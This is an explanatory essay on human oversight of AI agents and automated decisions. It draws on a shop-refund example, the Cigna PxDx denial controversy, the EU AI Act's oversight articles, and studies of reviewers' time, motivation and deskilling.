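Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight, and the clerk falls short on all of them:

- **Knowledge:** understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how to control it.
- **Observation:** seeing and interpreting its steps and assumptions as well as its answers.
- **Control:** being able to limit its tools and data, require confirmation or forbid an action.
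- **Timely intervention:** pausing, redirecting or reversing the agent's work before errors compound.

Intervention depends on the other three. Yet in the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders tended to concentrate on intervention and neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt takes less work to build than a readable explanation of the agent's steps. A complete log doesn't solve this. They cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. The log ran to 7,230 words, so checking that one answer would take about half an hour of reading.

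A case from the fruit-fly laboratory shows the conditions working together. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (the leg is on the ground) or "swing" (it is in the air). Ryo, the lead researcher, first looked at a graph of the left and right leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has already gone wrong. A second graph showed the leg's speed and the cutoff between stance and swing. Shading marked when the fly was walking, because the labels mean little while it grooms itself.

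Ryo knew what to look for because he knew flies, and the graphs let him see it early enough to act. The team could also set the cutoff in advance, which gave it some control over the method. Someone without Ryo's training would see only two wavy lines in the first graph. Even Ryo could miss the one-frame shift described earlier, because the legs still appear to alternate.

The shop could plot the agent's refusals for lateness by days since delivery. The 300 mistaken refusals would all appear before day 30, where there should be none. The clerk would see the problem in seconds if he knew that the time limit starts at delivery.

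Good oversight also depends on motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a different list of four conditions, by Sterz and colleagues. Two of them are self-control, which exhaustion can undermine, and the intention to do the job properly. A shop could give the clerk knowledge and power but weaken that intention by paying him for each case he clears.

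### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, published an investigation with The Capitol Forum into Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. Cigna's PxDx system checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of conditions for which the company accepts the billed test. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial. Internal documents showed that these doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims at once took 10 seconds. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared.

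At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At 3 minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, the full working time of about 43 doctors for those two months. The company had therefore designed a process that could not include individual review without far more staff.

If the figure is right, the doctors' signatures can have added very little to the outcome the list had already determined. The speed does not show that the denials were wrong, and ProPublica gave no error rate. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said it was meant to stop payment for unneeded or even harmful care.

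Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and cannot deny anyone care, because the review happens after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It says medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code and the relevant coverage policy, and can work efficiently because the policy already reflects the medical evidence. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

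Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to members and violated California's unfair competition law. According to Courthouse News, he thought treating a push of a button as a medical director's decision would conflict with the plan's plain language. When ruling on a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

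Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their denials, and they had no evidence to the contrary. A patient who receives a denial may have no independent way to find out how the company reached it.

Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that members asked the California court on 30 October to approve a class of 3 million people. Under the timetable in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments over a class run into March 2027 and trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, some selected by technology-assisted review. No court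 has yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

### What a day of checking can cover

The clerk who has one day to check 10,000 refunds faces the same problem. The work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes at 3 seconds per refund, and 500 hours at 3 minutes. Even at 33 seconds, the median time people needed with the consequence-based approval screen described earlier, he would need 92 hours. By giving him one day, the manager has determined how carefully he can read, regardless of his job description.

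He could use the same 8 hours and 20 minutes to read 166 randomly chosen requests for 3 minutes each. If 300 of the 10,000 are wrong because of the 30-day clause, his sample has a 99% chance of including at least one of them and would include about five on average. He would leave 9,834 requests unread but have a much better chance of understanding what had gone wrong. The shop would also have to stop claiming that a person checks every refund.

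### Whether requiring a person makes things safer

Many governments require a person to review an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, because they accept bad advice and reject good advice, but the policies still reassure everyone that somebody will catch the mistakes. An agency can then adopt an algorithm that would otherwise seem too unreliable or unfair to use, and blame the person who was supposed to check it when it fails.

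Green proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency goes ahead.

The shop manager would have to test the clerk before counting him as a safeguard. She could give him decisions with known errors and compare the results with those of the agent alone. The earlier reviewer, whose overrides raised the number of errors from 400 to 680, would fail this test. A fair test would also include people working without the agent, because an overworked office may have no evidence that its old method was better.

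Still, one good reason to keep people in charge is local knowledge, such as the phone call about the lost vanload. Green's test can measure its value, because a reviewer who knows something useful should improve the results. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County may have used such knowledge.

Accountability is harder to measure. Someone has to explain a decision, answer for it and change the practice that led to it. An agent can write an apology, but it has no job or reputation to lose. Counting errors would miss that people affected by a decision also have a claim to be heard by someone who can change it, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the machine.

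These are strong reasons for giving a person authority over the rules and over appeals. They are much weaker reasons for having someone approve every case, since a clerk with 3 seconds per case can't use local knowledge, explain the decision or hear the customer. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right wherever an institution presents case-by-case review as protection against error. For accountability and a hearing, it matters more whether the person has the power to change the result.

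### When the reviewer takes the blame

Suppose a customer on an island complains publicly that the shop refused her, and the shop's records show that the clerk approved the refusal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in the clerk's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to a failure in an automated system can absorb the blame for it, even if they had little power to prevent it, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

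One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light on the control panel had misled them. The light showed only that the system had signalled a valve to close, but the valve had stuck open.

The idea does not excuse everyone who signs off on a machine's decision. One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. She had formal authority to decide and perhaps could have objected to the pace. But other people at Cigna designed the list and the bulk sign-off, so blaming only her would leave the process unchanged.

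If the clerk could not have recognised the error in the time he had, or could not have corrected it, most of the responsibility belongs to the person who set his hours and permissions. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify beforehand who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, order it to redo the work or challenge a result before anyone relies on it. They also want employers to treat oversight as part of the job, with its own time and training, instead of adding it to a full workload.

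### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and exam grading. Shop refunds are not on the list. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

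- understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or a similar procedure

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

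Together the two articles cover most of what Passi and Singh ask for. But the articles set no minimum time per case or required rate of catching errors, so much depends on how regulators interpret "effectively". Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself. In the 2025 trial described earlier, flawed advice lowered doctors' scores even though they had all taken a course on AI.

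These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reports both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What overseers say they need

Faas and colleagues ran design workshops with 12 people who had marked university work in computer science or psychology. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers instructed them to look for errors and think about how they would approach the job in future.

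Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt useless or bored. They then switched to checking extreme marks, unusual answers and students close to failing. Some also chose the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable to check, which would be a poor way to find errors. One participant felt better about the work after deciding to look for students whom the AI had wrongly failed.

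The participants said they needed a clear role, an understanding of how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution to make, and contact with others doing the same work. They also designed screens on paper. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice for each answer because it drew them back into marking. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, and another added a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues.

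The strange-answers board may help staff notice patterns across cases. If three clerks shared the oddest refusals they had seen that day, they might realise that all the refusals came from the same island. Other requests carry risks. Several participants wanted to see the AI's confidence, but this would draw their attention away from errors it makes confidently. Some wanted a friendly character to discuss cases with, which Faas and colleagues warn could increase bias.

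The study had only 12 participants, aged 20 to 32, and nobody tested whether the designs helped people find more errors. Its clearest lesson is that the instruction "Check the AI's work" leads conscientious people to redo all of it. The manager should tell the clerk which refusals to read, what kind of error to look for and when to stop.

### Losing skill, or never gaining it

Bainbridge warned in 1983 that people who only supervise a machine lose the skill they need to correct it. Some recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. It covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the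 three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. It also followed doctors for only a few months. Still, these were experienced specialists, and the result concerns how they work without the AI, which is the situation that matters for oversight.

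New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a later test without AI, those given AI help averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. The experiment covered one short task, so it can't show what happens over a career.

The clerk who has never worked in returns is in the second position. He could settle a few dozen ordinary requests each week without seeing the agent's answer, then compare his decisions with the manager's. If the shop hid the agent's answer in one request out of ten, as it might do anyway to measure how much the answer influences decisions, both of them would get regular practice. This takes time that the agent was supposed to save, but the shop will need someone who can judge a refund when the agent gets one wrong.

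### When the affected person objects

The customer often has context that neither the agent nor the reviewer has. She knows when the parcel arrived and whether the lamp was already cracked, and she has a strong reason to share this information. An appeal can therefore add it to the case.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. An appeal should go to someone who can question the rule as well as how it was applied.

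Few people persist as he did. PBS News Hour reported that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. ProPublica found an internal Cigna estimate that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. But members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which mostly cover older people, appeal about one in five refusals to authorise a procedure, and about 80% of those appeals succeed, according to a later ProPublica article.

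An 80% success rate on appeal doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some win by adding information the first reviewer didn't have. If a fifth of refusals are appealed and 80% of those appeals succeed, 16% of all refusals are reversed, but nobody knows how many of the unappealed refusals would have been reversed on appeal.

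If the shop's customers appealed at these rates, the 300 people it wrongly refused under the 30-day clause would produce very different numbers of complaints:

| Share who appeal | Expected appeals | Customers still wrongly refused if the shop repairs only successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6 | About 299 |
| 5% | 15 | 285 |
| 20% | 60 | 240 |

The table assumes that every appeal succeeds. At the lowest rate, there is a 55% chance that nobody appeals, so a lack of appeals would be very poor evidence that the refusals were right. A company that saves money on every unchallenged refusal also has little reason to make appeals easy. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, said that from a cost perspective it makes sense to deny every claim and see which ones come back.

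A useful refusal letter gives the customer enough detail to find the mistake. If it says "We counted 34 days from your purchase on 2 March" instead of "Your request does not meet our policy", she knows to reply that the coat arrived a week later. The letter should also say how to reach a person who can change the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

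The shop should record which clause each successful appeal concerned. If the first 15 appeals all involve the 30-day clause, the manager can pause further refusals under it and read ten of the other refusals, chosen at random. She needs the random sample because people who appeal are not typical, and some may have shaped their story to fit the policy. If about six of the ten are wrong for the same reason, she can correct the clause, rerun all 500 cases refused under it and pay the 285 wrongly refused customers who never complained.
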